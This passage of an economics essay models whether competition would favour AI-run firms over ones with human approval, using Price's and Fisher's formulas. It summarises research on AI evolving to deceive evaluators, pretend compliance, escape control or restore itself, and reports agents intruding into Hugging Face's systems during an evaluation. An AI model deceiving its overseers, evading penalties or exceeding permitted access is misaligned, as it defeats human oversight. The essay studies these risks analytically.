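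The variance is also a poor early warning. Suppose the supervised firms' costs already have a standard deviation of £5, and therefore a variance of 25. When autonomous firms enter with 0.1% of the market, the variance rises only to about 26. They don't add as much to the variance as the existing differences do until they have nearly 3% of the market, which takes eleven or twelve years.

The 23-year figure depends heavily on how strongly growth is assumed to respond to cost. In the median French sector, shifts between firms implied that a firm twice as productive as its rival grew only about 0.8 points a year faster. If the £60 firm counts as one and a half times as productive as the £90 firm, the same slope gives it an advantage of about half a point a year, and it would take about 1,400 years to grow from 0.1% of the market to half. The argument that AI will quickly drive out supervised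 firms therefore holds only if the cost gap is wide and growth responds to cost about sixty times more strongly than it did in that French sector.

### What would shorten the time

Firms run by AI may have a larger growth response. In the simple account of investment, f is larger when a firm needs less capital to expand, and a firm whose main asset is software may need little. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas people need years to acquire expertise. They expect this to draw investors towards firms that rely on AI. Outside finance would let a firm grow faster than its own profits allow.

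Suppose autonomous firms had a growth response of 0.02 while supervised firms stayed at 0.01. The growth gap would start at 60 points and narrow to 40 by the midpoint, because the falling price would slow the autonomous firms' growth twice as much as their rivals'. Autonomous firms would reach half the market in about 13 years.

New firms would add to this. Founders quoted in The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) use AI agents to write code, register companies and make marketing videos, and one investor has seen start-ups earn tens of millions in their first year without venture capital. Journalists and investors tend to notice successes, so these accounts do not show how often such start-ups survive. But even a little entry matters while autonomous firms' market share is tiny. If new autonomous firms took another 0.1% of the market every year in the original example,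 autonomous firms would hold half of it after about 18 years instead of 23.

Large incumbents could shorten the time far more by switching. If supervised firms with 30% of the market dropped human approval on the same day, average cost would fall by £9 at once, which Price's formula would count as innovation. Autonomous firms would have half the market less than three years later. If instead a twentieth of the remaining supervised output switched every year, autonomous firms would reach half the market in about six years.

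A firm can also gain market share by buying other businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco start-up whose network of AI agents runs three small digital businesses. By the company's figures, one has more than doubled its monthly revenue since the purchase, another is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. A human owner still approves the most important decisions, so the businesses are only partly autonomous.

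### What would lengthen it

Autonomous firms would have to multiply their output by 500 to go from 0.1% to half of a market that isn't growing. That may be easy for software companies but very hard for companies that need factories, laboratories or electricity. The Irish Times describes an agent that is managing the construction of a biotech laboratory with a budget of roughly $500,000, but it still has to buy instruments and instruct contractors. If such limits held their growth to 15% a year, autonomous firms would need about 41 years to reach half the market, however large their profits.

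They also need customers. If a firm's sales grew only one percentage point faster than the market for each pound its price was below the average, selection would run at half speed, and the 23 years would become 46.

Separate markets would limit how far average cost could fall. Suppose AI can run a firm without approval only for customers who make up a fifth of the industry's sales, perhaps those who need standard paperwork and no site visits. Autonomous firms might take over that fifth, but average cost would then stop falling at £84. An economist who pooled the whole industry would calculate a cost variance of 144 and, with f at 0.01, predict a further fall of £1.44 a year. That fall would not happen, because the £60 firms and the £90 firms would no longer be competing for the same customers.

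Failures would slow the growth of autonomous firms even if their everyday costs were low. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents can take wrong actions whose effects are costly or irreversible, such as deleting files or making unauthorised payments. Suppose such accidents destroy a tenth of the autonomous firms' capacity each year. The growth gap falls from 30 points to 20, and these firms take about 35 years to reach half the market. If accidents destroyed 30% a year, autonomous firms would gain no share at all, although the survivors' unit costs would still be £30 lower than their competitors'.

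### Who pays for failures

A firm's growth depends on the costs it bears itself. Suppose autonomous firms spend £60 to make each unit, and their accidents cause another £20 of losses per unit. If the firms pay for all the losses, their unit cost is £80 and the growth gap is 10 points. If they pay £5 and their customers or strangers bear the other £15, their unit cost is £65 and the gap is 25 points. Autonomous firms then reach half the market in 28 years instead of 69, and part of their cost advantage comes from harm to others that they don't pay for.

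Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around this problem. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of having a person check the result depends on the person's wage and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A firm checks a task only if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Many tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, so running them unchecked becomes profitable. Liability and insurance raise the amount firms are willing to spend on checks, because they make firms pay for more of the harm that unchecked work causes. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how large the unchecked part of an economy would be.

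A proposed Delaware law shows how rules could widen or narrow the gap. According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, it would create companies that an AI agent runs for a single owner, who would not be liable for the company's debts unless he or she left it short of capital or used it for fraud or to break the law. Legal scholars told WHYY they doubted that the plan settled who would answer for harm. Limited liability is normal for companies, but here it would protect owners from the failures of a manager that no human supervises, so it could widen the private cost gap.

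The draft would also impose costs on such companies. The law firm Fasken explains in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) that they would have to hold a minimum amount of capital, tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity, and build guardrails into the AI before starting. The state legislature does not return until January 2027, and the draft generally limits each trial to 24 months. Two years is too short for a firm to gain much market share by growth alone. In the example, the autonomous share would rise from 0.1% to less than 0.2%.

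A penalty on unsupervised operation in effect raises its unit cost. A charge of £20 a unit would stretch the 23 years to 69, and a charge of more than £30 would reverse selection. A rule requiring human approval in every firm would remove this cost gap. Average cost would stay at £90, so buyers would give up a possible saving of £30 a unit to avoid whatever harm the approval prevented. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of AI agents, their ability to work on their own. The rule would also have to cover everyone who sells in the market, because autonomous firms abroad would keep their £30 advantage if it bound only domestic firms.

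### Oversight as a trait with its own covariance

Whether supervised firms lose ground is a separate question from how fast the mix of firms is changing. Give each firm a value z, which is 1 if people approve each step and 0 if they do not. The share-weighted mean of z is the supervised share of the market, and the covariance rule used for unit cost applies to it too:

dz̄/dt = Cov(g, z)

At the midpoint of the example, the covariance is −0.075, so the supervised share falls by 7.5 percentage points a year. The variance of growth rates is 0.0225. If the costs were swapped, with supervised firms at £60 and autonomous firms at £90, the supervised share would rise by 7.5 points a year. The variance would still be 0.0225, because it measures how fast the mix changes, whichever type is gaining.

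To find the sign of the covariance, let c be what human approval costs per unit, including delays, and r what it saves, including errors avoided, lower insurance premiums and any extra that buyers pay for a supervised product. If the firms are otherwise alike,

Cov(g, z) = −q(1 − q) f (c − r)

Supervised firms lose market share only if human approval costs more than it saves. The £30 gap in the example could arise because approval costs £50 a unit and saves £20. If approval saved £60 instead, supervised firms would grow faster and autonomous operation would die out.

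In some work, keeping people involved may save nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others on its own. In the first of their three studies, players were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Telling players whether a person or the AI had designed a game did not significantly change the difference. The people in this experiment directed the design and were not there to prevent harm, and a bad game wastes only about a minute of a player's time, so the result provides little evidence about work in which mistakes are expensive.

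### Cheaper forms of oversight

A firm can also keep human oversight without having people approve every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of oversight, in which people approve each decision, monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set goals and review overall results. Approval gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and people tend to rubber-stamp decisions when there are many of them. Monitoring is faster but depends on people staying alert. Reviewing results is easy to scale but reveals individual harm late.

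Suppose a product costs £50 to make before oversight and errors, and would suffer £30 of losses per unit if nobody checked anything.

| Oversight | Cost of oversight | Remaining losses | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | £35 | £5 | £90 |
| Monitoring | £5 | £10 | £65 |
| Reviewing results | £1 | £24 | £75 |
| None | £0 | £30 | £80 |

With f at 0.01, monitored firms grow 25 points a year faster than firms that approve each step and 15 points faster than firms with no oversight. Selection would then end human approval of individual steps but preserve human oversight in the form of monitoring. The figures could easily be different, but comparing only the top and bottom rows would leave out monitoring, which grows fastest here.

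### When oversight saves less over time

The savings from oversight may not last. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that people who rely on automation lose the skills needed to notice its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues add that if AI takes over routine work, junior staff get fewer chances to gain the experience that future checkers need.

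Suppose approval costs £30 a unit and at first saves £40, but the saving falls by £2 every year. If each type of firm starts with half the market, the supervised share rises to 56% after five years, returns to 50% after ten, and falls to 12% after twenty. In the early years, competition would seem to protect oversight. Mitchell and colleagues think that firms can slow the decline by training and rotating the people who oversee AI and by designing systems that keep them engaged. They don't measure how fast the decline would be without these steps.

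### Traits that travel with oversight

The covariance can also be negative when oversight pays for itself, because supervised firms may differ from autonomous ones in other ways. Suppose approval saves a net £5 a unit, but the firms that use it tend to be older and have other costs that are £20 higher. They then grow 15 points a year more slowly than autonomous firms and lose the market, although each would do worse without approval. Once they had gone, an autonomous firm that introduced approval would save £5 a unit and grow faster than its rivals, so oversight could return if firms still knew how to provide it.

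Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, saw selection remove a useful trait in a similar way. They ran markets of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions and differed only in their instructions. Altered copies of successful agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents were paid for every answer and charged for the text they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes. In another market, where the fine for a wrong answer was five times the payment, accuracy rose to 94%. Human oversight might disappear in the same way if customers rewarded only speed, and liability for mistakes could work like the fine.

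### Changes inside firms

Oversight can decline even if market shares stay the same. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's formula to organisations that contain both people and AI agents, and separates selection between groups from selection among the people and among the AI agents within each group. The corresponding split for oversight separates declines caused by market share moving to firms with less of it from declines caused by firms reducing their own.

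Suppose two firms each have half the market. People approve 80% of decisions in one and 40% in the other, and the second firm grows 10 percentage points a year faster. Selection lowers the average share of decisions that people approve, initially 60%, by one point a year. If both firms also hand three percentage points more of their decisions to AI each year, the average falls by four points a year, and selection accounts for a quarter of the decline.

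## Whether the principle applies to firms run by AI

In the earlier example of supervised and autonomous firms, the autonomous firms made the product for £60 a unit throughout, lower costs always meant faster growth, and no accident struck all the autonomous firms in the same year. But the software of real firms run by AI could rewrite itself, a fault in one widely used AI model could stop all these firms at once, or rivals could copy them before they gained much market share.

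### Why competition might favour AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made the evolutionary case early, through a speculative story. In the story, people at a company first check an AI's work carefully, but after months or years without a mistake, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose out to those that do.

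Hendrycks thinks the same competition shapes the AI systems themselves. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to do worse. He expects the most influential agents to be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own goals with little regard for people.

The advantage of the less scrupulous agent depends on law enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra £100 on each job and carries a one-in-ten chance of a £500 fine. The average gain is £50 a job. If the fine were £2,000, breaking the rule would lose £100 a job on average, so an agent that judged the odds correctly would obey the rule and gain nothing from being willing to break it.

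Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly because evolution depends on the number of generations, and software can copy itself in minutes. If one design leaves 1% more copies per generation than another and starts with 1% of all copies, it needs about 460 generations to reach half. That is 460 years if a generation lasts a year, and less than three weeks if it lasts an hour. The shorter time requires someone to reassign computing power every hour according to results. Customers and investors move their money much more slowly, so rapid copying would speed up selection between AI designs far more than selection between firms. Hendrycks also expects firms with weaker designs to copy better ones, which would narrow the cost differences between firms and might even slow selection between them.

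Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems seek power. They argue that economies serve people's needs partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. People could lose influence even while the economy grew.

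They also point out that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Suppose a person's work costs £40 in wages and £10 in contributions, and an AI does the same work for £45. A firm saves £5 by using the AI, but without the contributions, the supervised firm would have the lower cost and gain market share. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws in their favour. The cost gap would then widen as autonomous firms grew, whereas the earlier calculations held it fixed.

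Both works explain why selection might favour AI, but neither estimates how fast selection would act. Using Fisher's principle to estimate the speed would require figures for the cost gap between firms and for how strongly their growth responds to it.

### Selection by human choice

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection steered by human choice is more like domestication than natural selection. People decide which AI systems to build, buy and switch off, so they can favour obedient ones, as breeders favoured docile dogs.

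Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about which traits will spread. Their reply does not challenge Fisher's principle, because the replicator equation holds no matter who does the selecting.

Their argument is strongest when people can see the trait they care about, as a breeder can tell whether a dog bites. A buyer comparing a £60 product with a £90 one sees the prices but may not know whether a person approved the steps behind either. If the cheaper product came from a more autonomous firm, buyers who chose it would also select for autonomous operation without intending to. Managers choose AI systems more deliberately, but under pressure from competitors who may choose differently.

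### When AI designs its own successors

Breeding works because offspring resemble their parents. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris studies what happens to Fisher's result without that resemblance. In his model, each AI program designs successors that may be very different from itself. Humans decide how much computing power the successors get, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

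Under Price's formula, the change in mean fitness then equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, as before, plus the average difference in fitness between successors and the programs that designed them.

Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 3 and half have a fitness of 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection raises the mean by 0.5. If programs copied themselves exactly, three quarters of the next generation would have a fitness of 3 and the mean would be 2.5. If the programs with a fitness of 3 instead design successors with a fitness of 2, three quarters of the next generation have a fitness of 2 and the mean falls to 1.75. Selection still raised the mean by 0.5, but the worse designs lowered it by 0.75.

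Mean fitness can even fall to zero. Harris describes a single line of programs, each of which designs one successor worse than itself. There is no variance for selection to work on. He admits it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards a better design.

A program's long-run success depends on the average factor by which its whole line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation the first line is larger, by 2 to 1.5. After two it is smaller, by 2 to 2.25, and it stays smaller from then on. An economist who looked only at current growth would therefore wrongly expect the first line to end up larger.

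Harris then looks for conditions that make fitness rise again. He first requires that every program has at least a fixed chance of designing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least that chance times the best fitness any program can reach. This minimum can be very low. With a 10% chance and a best fitness of 3, it is 0.3, which would allow the population to shrink by 70% a generation. Mean fitness may also rise and fall forever.

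A stronger condition, which he calls locking, makes mean fitness approach the best reachable value. Every program must have a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and copies only itself. Suppose the chance is 10% and the best reachable fitness is 3. Programs that are not locked lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines, so their total number can grow by a factor of at most 2.7 per generation. A locked line with a fitness close to 3 grows faster than that and eventually takes over.

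The proof also requires a limit on fitness. Without one, new programs can keep appearing that are fit enough to vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If many of their successors fail, a large part of the population may have zero fitness generation after generation, even while mean fitness grows without limit.

A firm could do something like locking by keeping a tested version of its software in use in part of its business while AI rewrites the software used elsewhere. Its good methods would then survive a bad redesign. But Harris's model gives each program a fixed fitness, so it assumes a constant environment, as Metcalfe's principle does. A locked program that prepares tax returns correctly can start making errors when the tax rules change. In a changing market, a firm needs new versions as well as faithful copies of the old ones.

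Harris also considers programs that gain fitness both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two gains are additive and evolve independently, then under locking and limited fitness the population ends up with the maximum of both. Suppose usefulness can contribute up to 8 points of fitness and deception up to 4. A program can then reach the maximum of 12 only by being as deceptive as possible. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to exploit the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people. Firms whose customers cannot judge quality might face the same pressure to deceive.

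The model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the reuse of parts of older programs. It shows that Fisher's result is not guaranteed to hold for AI that designs itself, but it does not estimate how likely fitness is to fall in practice.

### Failures that strike many firms at once

Autonomous firms could have faithful copies and low costs and still lose in the long run. Suppose they grow 10% relative to supervised firms in nineteen years out of twenty. In the twentieth, a fault in the AI model they all use destroys nine tenths of their capacity. The average yearly outcome is a 5% gain (0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.05). But growth compounds, so a typical twenty years multiplies their size relative to supervised firms by 1.1¹⁹ × 0.1 = 0.61, a 39% decline.

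If the same accident struck a different twentieth of the autonomous firms each year, the group would gain a steady 5% a year. When the firms share an AI model, the losses all come at once. During the nineteen good years, Fisher's principle would correctly give the speed at which autonomous firms took market share, but projecting that speed forward would be wrong.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use this kind of risk to explain how competition could favour AI that helps people. They study copies of an AI model that compete for computing resources. Each copy either spends all its resources on copying itself or uses some to provide a service to humans. Now and then a failure hits all copies of the same model, and people may restore the copies that have helped them.

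Suppose helping costs a copy 10% of its resources and a failure happens in 5% of training and deployment cycles. Suppose also that people restore only the copies that helped, and that the AI cannot restore itself. If x is the share of copies that help, the group grows in proportion to 1 − 0.1x in a normal cycle and to x after a failure. Its long-run growth rate, apart from a constant, is

0.95 ln(1 − 0.1x) + 0.05 ln x

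which is highest when x is 0.5. A group in which no copy helped would grow fastest in normal cycles but would disappear at the first failure. Helping works like insurance, and in this case the most successful group has half its copies insured.

The incentive weakens if people misjudge which copies helped, or if the AI can restore itself. The table uses Lo and Zhao's formula with the same costs and risks. Accuracy is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, which is also the chance that they refuse an unhelpful one.

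| Accuracy of human help | AI's ability to restore itself, as a share of what people provide | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 100% | 53% | 0 |

These figures support Boudry and Friederich only in part. Human choice can favour AI that benefits people, but in this example it stops doing so once people judge wrongly about a quarter of the time. Helping also disappears once the AI can restore itself about half as well as people can, however accurately people judge.

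Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which the incentive could vanish. AI could invest in restoring itself, and once that took fewer resources than earning human help, selection would abruptly switch to favoring self-restoration. A growing number of AI copies could also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. And people might stop checking which copies deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit.

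Something similar could protect human oversight in firms. If customers, banks and insurers were quicker to rescue supervised firms after a widespread failure, oversight would be profitable in bad years, even though it lost money in good ones. This would work only if they could tell which firms were really supervised.

Even when incentives favour helpful AI, selection may produce fewer helpful copies than humans need. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity raises the growth of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it, more strongly as AI becomes more common. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the share of helpful copies rose enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. The outcome depended on when the failures happened. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation held back the AI population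 long enough for humans to grow, while an unsuccessful run had only one early failure.

All these outcomes take a long time. In the simulations, a population that human control had made mostly helpful typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to settle close to the long-run mix. Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities behind them.

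### Penalties that reward appearances

Humans also control AI directly by restricting systems that misbehave. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI can respond to such penalties by behaving well, ignoring them, pretending to behave well, or escaping human control. Behaving well reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15%, and escaping by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one case in ten. The table gives each type's growth factor relative to that of an AI that faces neither these reductions nor penalties.

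| Penalty, as a share of growth | Ignores the rules | Behaves well | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

An AI that behaves well keeps 0.9 of its growth, and inspectors' mistakes reduce that by a tenth of the penalty on average. At a penalty of 30%, it keeps 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.873, the highest figure in the row. At 90%, the mistakes reduce its growth so much that an AI that only pretends to behave well grows faster. With these numbers, selection favours good behaviour only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

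In the earlier example, a charge of more than £30 a unit on unsupervised firms reversed the direction of selection, assuming that inspectors could recognise supervision. If inspectors couldn't tell whether people studied each step or clicked "approve" without reading, a very large charge might mostly lead to more unread approvals.

Good behaviour may also fade after the penalties end. If it reduces growth by 5% per AI generation and brings no reward, well-behaved copies fall to about 8% of their former size relative to the others after 50 AI generations, which could take a single human generation.

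### When AI makes competitors more alike

A large cost gap between firms is possible only if they use AI differently. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that competition could push firms to replace workers even if the firms stayed identical.

In one model, each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to give to AI, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Suppose a task costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when an AI does it. Replacing the worker also costs the industry £35 in lost sales, because the worker has less money to spend. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that replaces the worker saves £70 but loses only £3.50 in sales, and its rivals lose the other £31.50.

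With integration costs that rise to £100 for the last task, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated only 35%, which would raise profit by about £6.10 per unit instead of £1.20. Each firm still automates the larger share because it earns more by doing so, whatever its rivals do.

Average cost falls from £100 to about £76, and all of the fall counts as innovation because no firm gains market share. In this model, better AI does not help the firms as a group, because each hopes to take customers from the others and their gains cancel out. Competition could therefore lead firms to replace most human workers without any of the market selection that Fisher's principle describes.

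Using AI could also reduce the variety on which future improvement depends. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model people who learn a skill by copying the best person they know. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better, and the next generation copies them. In the model, AI reduces the average learning error but also makes the results more alike. The researchers compare people who use AI for suggestions (complement users) with people who let it do most of the work (substitute users).

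An example with 1,000 learners who all copy the same person shows the trade-off. Without AI, the typical error is 4 and the spread of results is 1, in arbitrary units of skill. In one of the researchers' comparisons, using AI as a complement reduces the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while using it as a substitute halves both.

| | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
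|---|---|---|
| No AI | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Complement users | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Substitute users | −1.7 | +1.7 |

Substitute users perform best on average, so an individual benefits from becoming one. But a group's progress depends on its best learner, because everyone copies that person next, and a group of complement users improves more than twice as fast as a group of substitute users. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, which started with 10% of people using AI, complement users overtook substitute users after 18 generations of learning.

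When anyone could copy anyone else's way of using AI, substitute users took over, because individuals copied whoever was doing better at the time. Complement users could win if people mostly copied members of their own group, because groups that kept more variety then had time to pull ahead. Across repeated simulations, complement users won reliably only when people learned from their own group more than about 90% of the time.

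The model is about people's skills, not firms, and the researchers acknowledge that it lacks strong empirical support. Still, it suggests a risk for industries in which every firm relies on the same AI. If growth depended on skill as before, halving the standard deviation of skill among firms would cut the speed of selection to a quarter. Firms that kept their own methods might preserve more variety, but they would have to survive the early years, when their rivals were doing better.

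### Signs of a cost gap so far

Companies have begun to report large labour savings from AI, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list several cases. Block, an American payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. Devin, an AI coding agent that Goldman Sachs and Infosys use, lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five.

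We can learn little about unit costs or growth from these cases. A company that sheds staff may lose output, and it pays for computing, for integrating the software and for mistakes. Executives may also prefer to blame job cuts on AI rather than on weak sales. If Block kept its output with half its staff, its output per worker would double. If its growth then responded as weakly to productivity as in the median French manufacturing sector, Block would grow only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than before.

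Job cuts do not make a company autonomous. In most companies people still set the goals and approve important decisions, as the owner does in the small businesses that Skyfall's agents run. Approval might become relatively more expensive as AI improves, however. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed that the cost of paying people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitive as the AI gets more reliable. Suppose it costs £1 to check a piece of work. If one piece in ten contains a mistake, finding each mistake costs £10 on average. If one in a thousand does, it costs £1,000, and checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would do more than £1,000 of damage.

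Some mistakes by AI agents would be hard to include in a firm's unit cost, especially when they harm outsiders and many agents make them together. Lo and Zhao recount that during an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not running a business, but the intrusion had both features. A firm may also have to stop its agents after such an incident, and a two-week halt would lose it about 4% of a year's output.

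### What firm-level data would show

To see a gap opening, economists would need yearly records of each firm's unit cost, prices, output and use of AI. The costs would have to include computing, oversight, insurance and losses from accidents. They would also need to know which decisions people approve, because a firm can use AI heavily and still keep people in charge.

The statistics used in the studies of European and American manufacturers would be poorly suited to testing the principle on firms run by AI. An autonomous firm with no staff would not appear in them, and its value added per employee would be impossible to calculate.

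The most useful early sign would be a steady rise in the autonomous firms' odds. If their market share rose from 0.5% to 0.7% to 0.98% over two years, the odds would have grown by about 40% a year, which corresponds to a growth gap of 34 percentage points. At that rate, autonomous firms would hold half the market about fourteen years later. If their costs were £60 and other firms' were £90, the industry's average cost would have fallen by only 14 pence in those two years.

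The same rise in share could also happen without any difference in growth, if supervised firms stopped requiring human approval. Economists would have to compare the growth over time of firms whose oversight did not change. Those firms would also need to be similar in age and size and sell to the same customers, since new firms often grow quickly whether AI runs them or not.

A lead in growth would have to last for selection to matter. A firm that cuts its costs, grows once and then returns to its old growth rate fits the pattern that Dosi and colleagues found in manufacturing. Rivals may adopt the same AI within a year or two, so the data should show both how wide the cost gap between particular firms is and whether it persists.

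Economists would also need to know which AI model each firm depends on, to judge how many could fail together. Even then, a few good years could be misleading. In the example where a shared fault destroys nine tenths of autonomous firms' capacity once in twenty years on average, a ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no such failure. Such a record would show autonomous firms growing 10% a year relative to their rivals, although they would lose in the long run.
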